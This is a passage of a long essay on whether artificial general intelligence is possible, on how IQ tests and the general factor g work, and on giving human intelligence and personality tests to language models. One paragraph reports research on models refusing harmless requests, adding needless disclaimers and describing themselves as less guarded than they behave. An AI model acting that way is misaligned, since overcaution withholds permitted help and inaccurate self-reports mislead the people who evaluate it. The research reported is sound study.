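Landgrebe and Smith's critics have two theoretical replies. One relies on theorems from 1989 showing that even a simple neural network, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that these theorems don't show that training will find the right network. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function, whereas people's behaviour shifts with context. This is less convincing, because a fixed function can take the context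 as part of its input, as an LLM does whenever the earlier part of a conversation changes its answer to a question.

The other reply starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the thesis to physics by proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. By his standard, an ordinary computer could not perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could. If he is right, and the brain is a finite physical system, some computer could simulate a person's brain and would presumably behave as intelligently as that person.

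Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that means describing about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy and information with, and nobody can measure all that. Finally, they say that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world and would not predict that world.

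The measurement problem is a good reason to doubt that anyone will simulate a brain particle by particle. It does not show that a simulation needs that much detail, or that brain simulation is the only route to AGI. The complaint about prediction seems mistaken, because a simulated person would be no worse off than a living one, who also follows one path through a world they cannot fully predict.

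Landgrebe and Smith accept that a simulation may be possible in principle, but maintain that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. This is a weaker claim than mathematical impossibility. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish arguments that digital consciousness is strictly impossible from arguments that it faces serious practical obstacles. If the same distinction applies to intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith claim that machine intelligence is strictly impossible but give reasons to think it is difficult in practice.

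They also reject high benchmark scores as evidence of general ability, because tests may contain errors or leak into training data. They acknowledge that bad tests don't show AGI to be impossible, but they predict that fresh tests will show that machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, since almost any long message to a chatbot is a new sequence, and chatbots routinely cope with such messages. If they mean problems with an unfamiliar structure, researchers can test the prediction by giving machines such problems.

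### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that learning to reproduce it from data would take an astronomical amount of time. Their theorem is named after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who can use any machine-learning method, present or future. She has perfect data on how people behave in different situations, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

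Dr Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves in human-like ways slightly more often than chance. If there are eight possible actions in every situation and people might take two of them, choosing at random gives human-like behaviour 25 per cent of the time. Her program must beat 25 per cent by a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success is more than negligible.

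The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a limit on program size. Either some fast program within the limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found fast methods. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, though they have not proved it.

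Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour.
2. Run the learning method on a sample of these pairs.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs, and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat several times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

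A fast method for AI-by-Learning would provide a fast solution to a problem that supposedly has none, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately, however impressive it looks.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the first step. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample, but Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves usually follow the rules of chess. A method that exploited this structure could succeed on human data and fail completely on Hirahara's strings without contradiction.

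The same proof would show that nobody can train a network to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. Guerzhoy gives a simpler case, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would make even that impossible to learn, because it doesn't depend on what the data are about. The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every function of a certain kind, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it covers a far wider range of problems than the one of interest.

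Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her co-authors stress that their distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample it. But this restriction still allows data that no person would ever produce. He also considers a possible repair to the argument, which is that people can carry out complicated procedures with pencil and paper, including encrypting messages, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a secret code. However, the procedure may be easy to learn if the data include the working. If the data leave out the secret key, no machine could predict the coded messages, but neither could another person.

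Guerzhoy argues that proving human behaviour either learnable or unlearnable would require a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. He does not claim to have shown that it is learnable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated that AI systems are decoys and "cannot scale", but these claims do not fill the gap in the proof.

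Even a complete proof would not settle whether ordinary human situations are already too complex, because NP-hardness only describes how difficulty grows as situations get more complex. Dr Ingenia's program also has to behave as people do, which general intelligence doesn't require. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose.

### Crane and Rippon on programs without goals

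The philosopher Tim Crane argues on conceptual grounds that there can be no program for general intelligence. Every computer program needs a defined goal, he reasons, and general intelligence has none because it can't be reduced to any single task. He also considers the idea of AGI too vague to study scientifically. *Kann KI denken?*, the Austrian newspaper Kurier's account of a January debate at the Central European University, reports his argument.

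His opponent, Simon Rippon, replied that developers no longer program such systems step by step. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions and uses feedback to make successful ones more likely. Rippon argued that developers don't need an exact definition of intelligence if they can recognise intelligent behaviour. He thought that systems combining language, logic and vision might eventually become generally intelligent, however they worked inside.

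Crane could answer that the feedback is itself a defined goal. It is, but a training goal need not describe everything the system learns to do. Pretraining gives an LLM a single precise goal, yet the resulting model can translate, write programs and explain jokes. A program can also get its goals from outside, as when someone types a destination into a route planner. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula depends on a reference machine, but it still shows that a goal can be both exact and general.

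Crane's argument is more persuasive as a warning to companies that announce AGI as a target without explaining how they would recognise it. He also warned against judging thought by behaviour alone, an issue made famous by John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Rippon replied that much of human intelligence is unconscious too, which makes it harder to distinguish thinking from simulating thought. But that dispute is about whether a successful machine would really think, so it can't show that building one is impossible.

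### Ruling out machines without ruling out brains

The human brain is a useful test for all four arguments. It makes mistakes, learns from limited experience in a changing world, and has no single defined task. If any of these facts made general intelligence impossible, people would not have it.

Guerzhoy applies this test to arguments about computing time. The Earth, a physical system, produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P = NP, meaning that many problems that seem to have no fast solution do have one, or human language arose by an extraordinarily unlikely accident. The accident is logically possible, since only a planet where it had happened would contain anyone to discuss it. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt that the task is intractable or that P and NP differ.

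Evolution had far more time than engineers do, as a sceptic might point out, but extra time helps little against exponential growth. Suppose the work needed to find an intelligent system doubles with each extra bit needed to describe a situation. Four billion years is 100 million times as long as forty years, which would let evolution handle only about 27 more bits. A trillion trillion organisms living in parallel would add about 80, for a total of roughly the number of bits a computer uses to store a 13-letter word.

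Evolution's success shows that some physical process can produce general intelligence, but not that machine learning will. Evolution did not learn by copying samples of human behaviour, as LLMs do. Engineers may also be unable to reproduce what evolution did at a reasonable cost. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever understand the brain well enough to copy it, but they would still have to rule out learning, simulated evolution and designs that work nothing like a brain.

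A proof that machines cannot have general intelligence, but humans can, must identify something that general intelligence requires, that brains have and that no machine could have. Penrose has proposed a physical process in the brain that no Turing machine can reproduce. Physicists would have to establish that this process exists, and neuroscientists would have to establish that thinking depends on it. Even then, the proof would apply only to computers, because engineers might be able to build another kind of machine that used the same process.

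## What intelligence tests measure in people

People are the only accepted example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how people differ in it, mainly with IQ tests. What a score shows about someone's wider abilities depends on how psychologists produce it and why it correlates with other abilities.

### How IQ tests work

Test designers begin with many more questions than they need. They may ask people to define words, repeat digits backwards, complete abstract patterns or copy a design with blocks. They try the questions out and drop most of those that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong, since these do little to rank people. They also drop questions that high scorers are no more likely to get right than low scorers.

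The publisher norms the finished test by giving it to a large sample of people who resemble the population at each age. It then rescales the marks so that each age group has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ therefore gives a person's rank among people of the same age. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 per cent of them, but does not have 30 per cent more intelligence than average.

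Test norms go out of date as people's performance changes. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (Kanaya and Magine, 2024) describes the Flynn effect, a worldwide rise in test performance over about 70 years that has recently levelled off or reversed in some countries. The gains were larger on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, than on general-knowledge questions, where they were very small. Researchers still don't fully understand why.

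### Spearman's discovery

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's marks with their musical ability and their ability to tell two notes apart. He measured each relationship with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These are his results from a preparatory school for boys:

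| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Boys who were good at one thing tended to be good at the others, even when the skills had little obvious connection, such as French and music. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many populations and with many kinds of test.

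Spearman attributed it to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" that all the activities shared to different degrees. He also argued that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination were practically the same thing, but his data support this claim much less well. After he corrected for measurement error, one estimate of the correlation between them was 1.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged it with a second estimate of 0.96 and got exactly 1.

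The general factor, or g, is the statistical summary of the positive manifold. Researchers often calculate it as the first principal component, a weighted total of all the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the share it usually captures at 40 to 60 per cent. For example, if ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.45, the first component accounts for about half of the variation.

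Any set of tests that all correlate positively with each other will produce a general component like g, so finding one adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. A more informative finding is that g hardly depends on which tests are used. Krakauer cites research in which the g-factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

Half of the variation lies outside g, and much of it also follows a pattern. Spearman noticed that two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not share with two French exercises. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers, with g at the top. The middle layer consists of broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what someone has learned). The bottom layer consists of narrow abilities, such as vocabulary or memory for strings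 of digits. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on this theory.

### How strongly g predicts success at work

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among the outcomes that g predicts. Psychologists have argued most about how strongly g predicts job performance. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis of twentieth-century data lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, a 2023 analysis of 153 samples from this century totaling 40,740 people, found a correlation of 0.22.

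Even 0.22 is a corrected figure, which the researchers raised from 0.16 because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and employers have often already turned away the lowest scorers. Some personnel psychologists think they should have corrected for more, and object that supervisors' ratings overlook how much a worker knows about the job.

The size of the correlation affects how much an employer can learn from a test score. If a worker scores higher than 84 per cent of people, an employer should expect that worker to do the job better than about 70 per cent of colleagues at a correlation of 0.51, but better than only 59 per cent at 0.22. Without a test, the employer would guess 50 per cent. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, a professional body for workplace psychologists, reports that the 2022 reanalysis found structured interviews may predict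 performance better than cognitive tests.

### One capacity or many small ones

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a particular network within it. On all these views, g is a real property of each person and causes their scores. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare tests on this view to poor thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because they all respond to the temperature. They object that after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what g is. Perhaps g is more like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause it.

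The Edinburgh psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between tests do not require a single cause. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) describes an experiment in which he and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary pupils. A pupil's mark on each of ten "tests" was the total of certain dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. The marks still passed Spearman's statistical check for a general factor. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from many overlapping ones.

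He later turned the idea into a theory of the mind. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, supposes that the mind has a great many small elements, which he calls bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, that a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other, and that a test score is the sum of the elements used. Test A uses 40 per cent of the elements and test B uses 90 per cent:

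1. A uses 400 elements and B uses 900.
2. Since the samples are random, B should include about 90 per cent of A's elements, so the tests share about 360.
3. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 400 × 900, which is 360 ÷ 600, or 0.6.

The size of the mind doesn't affect the correlation, which is the square root of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.6. People who do well on A will tend to do well on B, even though this imaginary mind has no general capacity.

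Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson brought in general ability under another name. Any bond can help with any test, so each bond is a small piece of general ability. Thomson's formula is also the same as Spearman's, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. If those are the square roots of 0.4 and 0.9 (about 0.63 and 0.95), the product is again 0.6.

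Tredoux is right about the algebra, but the two theories still describe the mind differently. If g is a single capacity, anything that improves it should improve performance on every test. In Thomson's theory, strengthening one element of the mind helps only with the tests that use it. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 comparison of the two models, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable even though they offer "radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

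Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is a recent development of Thomson's idea that makes the overlap less random. In their theory, some processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, take part in almost every test, while others serve only verbal or only spatial tasks. Tests correlate because they share the more general processes, but no single process is g. Critics of sampling theories object that some very simple tests are closely related to g, and that brain damage can impair one ability while sparing the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues question the strength of the evidence for these objections.

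### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues prefer a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. They borrowed their equations from ecology, where the equations describe species that help one another grow.

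Each ability in the model grows towards a limit that depends on genes and environment, plus a boost from the other abilities. With only two abilities, growth stops when

vocabulary = its own limit + m × reasoning

reasoning = its own limit + m × vocabulary

where m is the strength of the help. If m is 0.2 and both limits are 10, both abilities settle at 12.5. Now give another child a vocabulary limit of 14 and leave the reasoning limit at 10. Vocabulary rises to 16.7, but reasoning also rises, to 13.3. Across many children whose two limits were equally variable and unrelated, the abilities would correlate at about 0.38.

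Gilles Gignac argued that if mutualism were correct, the correlations should be weak in early childhood and stronger later, whereas g seems stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his reasoning. As with Thomson's theory, the correlations cannot show whether mutualism is correct, because a simple version of it predicts exactly the same correlations as a single common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues think all the explanations may be partly right, and have proposed a model that combines them.

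All the theories have to explain a fact about differences between people, not about how any one person thinks. If everyone had identical abilities, test scores would not correlate, so there would be no g, but each person would still be intelligent. A single factor in the scores therefore does not show that the brain has a single module for intelligence.

### What the tests leave out

The same point explains why people complain that intelligence tests are narrow. A question that half the population gets right is very useful for ranking people, but one that everyone gets right doesn't distinguish between them. Test designers therefore have little reason to ask people to pick up a cup, find a door or follow a conversation, even though someone who could do none of these things would be in serious trouble.

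Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that seeing, grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotions all take very complex processing and belong in any serious account of intelligence. Engineers found how complex seeing is when they tried to get computers to work out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the puzzles in an IQ test are at best correlated with a wider set of abilities "in one species".

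Goldfeder and colleagues cited Moravec's paradox against the idea that humans are general. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning was recent and only seemed difficult because we were not yet very good at it.

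If Moravec was right, his paradox and the narrowness of intelligence tests have the same cause. Abilities that evolution has refined in almost everyone vary too little to be useful in a test, and we also fail to notice how complex they are. The paradox is a rule of thumb, and computers have become much better at vision and speech since he described it. But it suggests that a test for ranking people will leave out many of the abilities an engineer would have to build into a machine.

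Intelligence tests are narrow as a description of the human mind, but psychometricians can reasonably argue that this does little to reduce the tests' usefulness for ranking people. A test doesn't have to include everything it helps to predict, and it can leave out an ability that everyone has when the aim is to compare one person with another. An employer choosing between two accountants, for example, learns nothing from the fact that both can recognise a face.

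### Gardner, Gould and Sternberg

Other critics deny that the tests do even this job properly. The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones, and that a single score hides them. The usual reply is that most of these abilities are correlated. Music had the lowest correlations in Spearman's table, but they still ranged from 0.40 to 0.63. Correlations of that size easily allow exceptions, and Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. CHC theory partly supports Gardner, since its broad abilities are distinct, but they are not independent of one another.

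Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had mistaken g, a piece of mathematics, for a thing in the head. He pointed out that other, equally valid ways of analysing the same scores produce several factors and no g. Defenders answer that those factors are usually correlated, so g reappears when the factors themselves are analysed, and that an arbitrary artefact would vary more from one set of tests to another. This is a good answer to the charge that g is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that g is a thing in the head, because mutualism and Thomson's theory would both produce an equally stable statistic without any such thing.

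A person can doubt that g is a cause and still find test scores useful. Thomson warned against "reifying" factors, yet he was one of the busiest test makers of his day. According to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

Robert Sternberg objected that the tests favour analytical thinking over creative and practical intelligence. Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g, replied that the evidence for a separate practical intelligence was thin. The research on jobs is compatible with Sternberg's view, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. But effort, experience, luck and supervisors' moods must also explain some of the rest, so it can't count as evidence for practical intelligence until someone measures that separately.

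### From a test score to other abilities

A good score on one mental test is a good reason to expect a good score on another. If two tests correlate at 0.6, someone who scores 130 on the first should score about 118 on the second, and about two-thirds of such people will score between 106 and 130. Test scores can also support predictions about school or work when researchers have measured the link, though the predictions about work are weak. All these predictions rest on correlations, whatever causes them, so they don't require g to be a real capacity.

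A test score indicates a person's other abilities only if the person belongs to a population in which the score and those abilities are correlated. Scores on abstract patterns rose far more across generations than scores on general knowledge (the Flynn effect), so a given result on Raven's Matrices did not imply the same general knowledge in 1950 as in 2000. Training on a particular kind of question can also raise a score without improving much else.

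We also assume that someone with an IQ of 130 can recognise a friend, pour a glass of water and remember this morning's conversation. The test does not measure these abilities. We assume them because nearly all people have them, thanks to similar bodies and brains and growing up among other people, and we would assume the same of someone with an IQ of 90. A machine's score on the same test gives no grounds for this assumption, so researchers have to test these abilities directly.

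## Giving human intelligence tests to machines

Researchers have given LLMs the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test for adults, along with pattern puzzles, memory tasks and university entrance exams. The results are awkward to express as an IQ, because an IQ is a rank among people of the same age and a model has no age group. A reported IQ of 120 means that the model got as many questions right as a person with that score would.

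That number can change a great deal with the form of the questions. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use on people into a set called NeuroCognition, and gave it to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Pattern puzzles in text and in pictures

One of the three is Raven's Matrices. The test-taker sees a grid of nine cells with the last one missing, and must fill it in by working out the rules that govern the rows and columns. Haznitrama and colleagues took 140 picture puzzles from a public collection and wrote a program to generate 200 new text puzzles. For example, each string in a row might be two characters longer than the one before. The models answered the text puzzles twice, once by choosing from eight options and once by writing their own string,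 which a program checked against the rules.

| Percentage correct | Text, eight options | Text, free answer | Pictures, eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43 | 44 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 60.5 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 38.5 | 22 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69 | 55.5 | 10 |

Guessing among eight options would give 12.5 per cent. The best model on the pictures, Qwen3-VL-235B, managed only 49 per cent.

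Only nine people took the text version, and the human figure for the picture version comes from an earlier study. As a rough illustration, though, Grok 4 Fast's 69 per cent on the text version is about 1.6 standard deviations above those nine people's average, which would correspond to an IQ of about 123. It did no better than guessing on the picture version, so a single IQ would not describe either result.

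Another problem is that a model's training text may include published questions and their answers. Memorisation can't explain the good scores on the text puzzles, which were new. The models did worse on the picture puzzles, even though those had been public since 2019. The format also differed between the two sets, so these results don't isolate the effect of publication.

Some of the models' mistakes are visible in their written reasoning, where they described features that were not in the picture or looked for elaborate symmetries when a simple rule applied. Hints about which patterns to look for made no reliable difference. The four models that allowed step-by-step reasoning to be switched off scored higher on the multiple-choice text puzzles without it, perhaps because long deliberation gave them more chances to be misled by the wrong options.

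### Hidden tokens and changing rules

The second test measures spatial working memory. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time until it turns up. The token then moves to a box where it has not yet been. A good player avoids boxes that cannot hold it. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable mistakes. A player who finds every token but wastes 3 of 30 guesses scores 0.9.

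People taking this test normally have to remember which boxes they have opened. An LLM retains nothing from one turn to the next except the text it receives, so Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models a full record of earlier moves. They tested eleven people both with and without this record, and it raised their average score from 0.90 to 0.98.

Nine of the ten models scored a perfect 1 on the version with eight boxes described in text. With twelve boxes and two tokens shown only in pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79, GPT-5 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.005, while people with the record averaged 0.96. Adding text to the same pictures raised GPT-5's score to 0.99. Some results were erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

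Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the boxes, while LLMs struggle to use information they already have. That seems right for some models. Qwen3-VL made about 80 guesses on the harder text version, where it had no picture to misread, and about 19 of them opened boxes that could no longer hold a token. But the conclusion is too strong for the picture results. Grok 4.1 Fast used all 64 guesses on the easy picture version, and about 51 of them pointed to places where there was no box, so the test didn't measure its working memory.

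In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. More models reached the human range on this test than on either of the others. The weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule, when they either stopped following it or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

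Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the box and card tasks were hardest for each test-taker. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was 0.79. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with people's about as strongly, at 0.72 and 0.79, but the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. A similar order of difficulty is one sign of a human-like pattern of performance, though ten versions of two tasks provide little evidence.

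### Two ways to the same answer

Consider a question from the kind of number-series test that psychologists use to measure reasoning:

1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ?

An intelligence test might ask for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. A person can work out that the answer is 13 by noticing that each number from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. A model may instead remember the answer, because this series, known as the Fibonacci sequence, appears in many textbooks and web pages. Both would get the same point, so the score doesn't show whether the answer came from reasoning or memory.

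A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. This question has construct validity only for test-takers who don't already know the series. A mathematician would recall the answer too. Publishers keep real test questions confidential, so they can usually assume that people haven't studied them, but no one can safely assume this about a system trained on much of the internet.

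Changing the numbers in a series helps to show whether a test-taker knows the rule or only remembers the famous version. The series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19, 31 follows the same rule as the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, so the next number is 50. A test-taker who has only memorised the Fibonacci series will fail this one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends checks of this kind because companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests.

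People and models may differ in more than recall when they take the same test. Repeating six digits backwards tests a listener's memory, but a model that receives the digits as text can still read them while it answers. A perfect score would therefore measure the model's reading and copying.

### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new ones. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

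Their main technical objection concerns measurement invariance. A test has this property if two test-takers with the same level of the trait it measures have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A maths test full of long English word problems lacks this property when some pupils are fluent in English and others are still learning it. Two pupils who are equally good at maths will get different scores if one is still learning English, because the test partly measures that pupil's English.

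In the simplest version, psychologists model the answer to a question as

answer = α + λ × trait + noise

where α is a baseline and λ, the loading, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. If λ differs between people and machines, the same difference in scores doesn't mean the same difference in the trait.

Sühr and colleagues examine a personality questionnaire item that asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a human sample, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation.

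This comparison illustrates the method but is weaker as evidence. The human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe differences between repeated runs of one model. Asking one person the same question a hundred times would reveal little about how people differ. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Treating each model as an individual is also difficult, because nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals.

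Other studies have tested whether human questionnaires predict how models behave. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had them write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people of different races and advise on moral dilemmas. The models answered fairly consistently when the wording changed, but less so when the answer options came in reverse order. Their scores did not match their behaviour in the tasks, and for sexism and racism the two were negatively correlated.

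Writing new questionnaires for machines doesn't necessarily solve this. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' replies was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick scored as slightly less guarded than average on the questionnaire, while human raters found it far more guarded. Researchers therefore need to check new tests against behaviour as much as borrowed ones.

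These questionnaires ask for self-description, so they are weaker evidence against ability tests. A model can describe itself as cautious when it isn't, but to do well on an ability test it has to solve problems, such as new matrix puzzles. A correct answer shows that the model can solve that problem in that format, but not that it has the other abilities of a person with the same score.

Tests can be useful for comparing models even if nobody knows exactly what they measure, as Sühr and colleagues accept. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests with new pictures, the models kept almost the same ranking although their scores changed. But such rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data. People are not trained on that data, so a model that beats them on one test may well lose to them on a similar one.

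### The AGI Score

The most ambitious use of human testing so far is the AGI Score, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025 to measure how close a system comes to a well-educated adult. It covers ten domains from CHC theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities, and each domain is worth 10 points. A system that can do everything tested scores 100 per cent.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
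|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
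| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, moving a pointer |

GPT-5's ten scores (9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3) total 57 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues score no later model, so this represents the state of the art in 2025.

GPT-5 earned over half its points in knowledge, literacy and mathematics, where it scored 29 out of 30. It scored 28 out of 70 on the other seven domains. The choice of domains therefore affects the total considerably. If those three counted as one domain, GPT-5's score would fall to 47 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

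The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. The tasks test whether a system can recall an address from earlier in the day, summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw yesterday, or keep applying a format it learned that week. Because conversations don't change the network itself, a model on its own starts each new one with no memory of the last. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Developers get around it by feeding long documents back into the model or letting it search stored files, but Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They think the methods are too costly and unreliable for work that builds on weeks of experience.

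The grades are less exact than they look because the AGI Score has no fixed set of questions. It has task descriptions and examples, and graders use the best tests available, so two careful graders could reach different totals. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to feedback, for which the example task is the Wisconsin card test. Yet Haznitrama and colleagues found that more models performed at a human level on that test than on any other they used. The two studies may have set up the test differently, in which case the score depends partly on the setup.

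### When strengths cannot offset weaknesses

Adding up points lets a system make up for one failure with success elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at calculus. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise uneven scores:

1. Choose a number p and raise each domain's score to the power p.
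2. Average the results.
3. Raise that average to the power 1/p.

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. When p is ½, it means averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result. Two domains at 50 still give 50, but one at 100 and one at 0 give only 25. With each domain in the table rescaled to a maximum of 100, the square roots of GPT-5's ten scores add up to about 70. Their average is about 7, and squaring it gives a score of about 49, down from 57.

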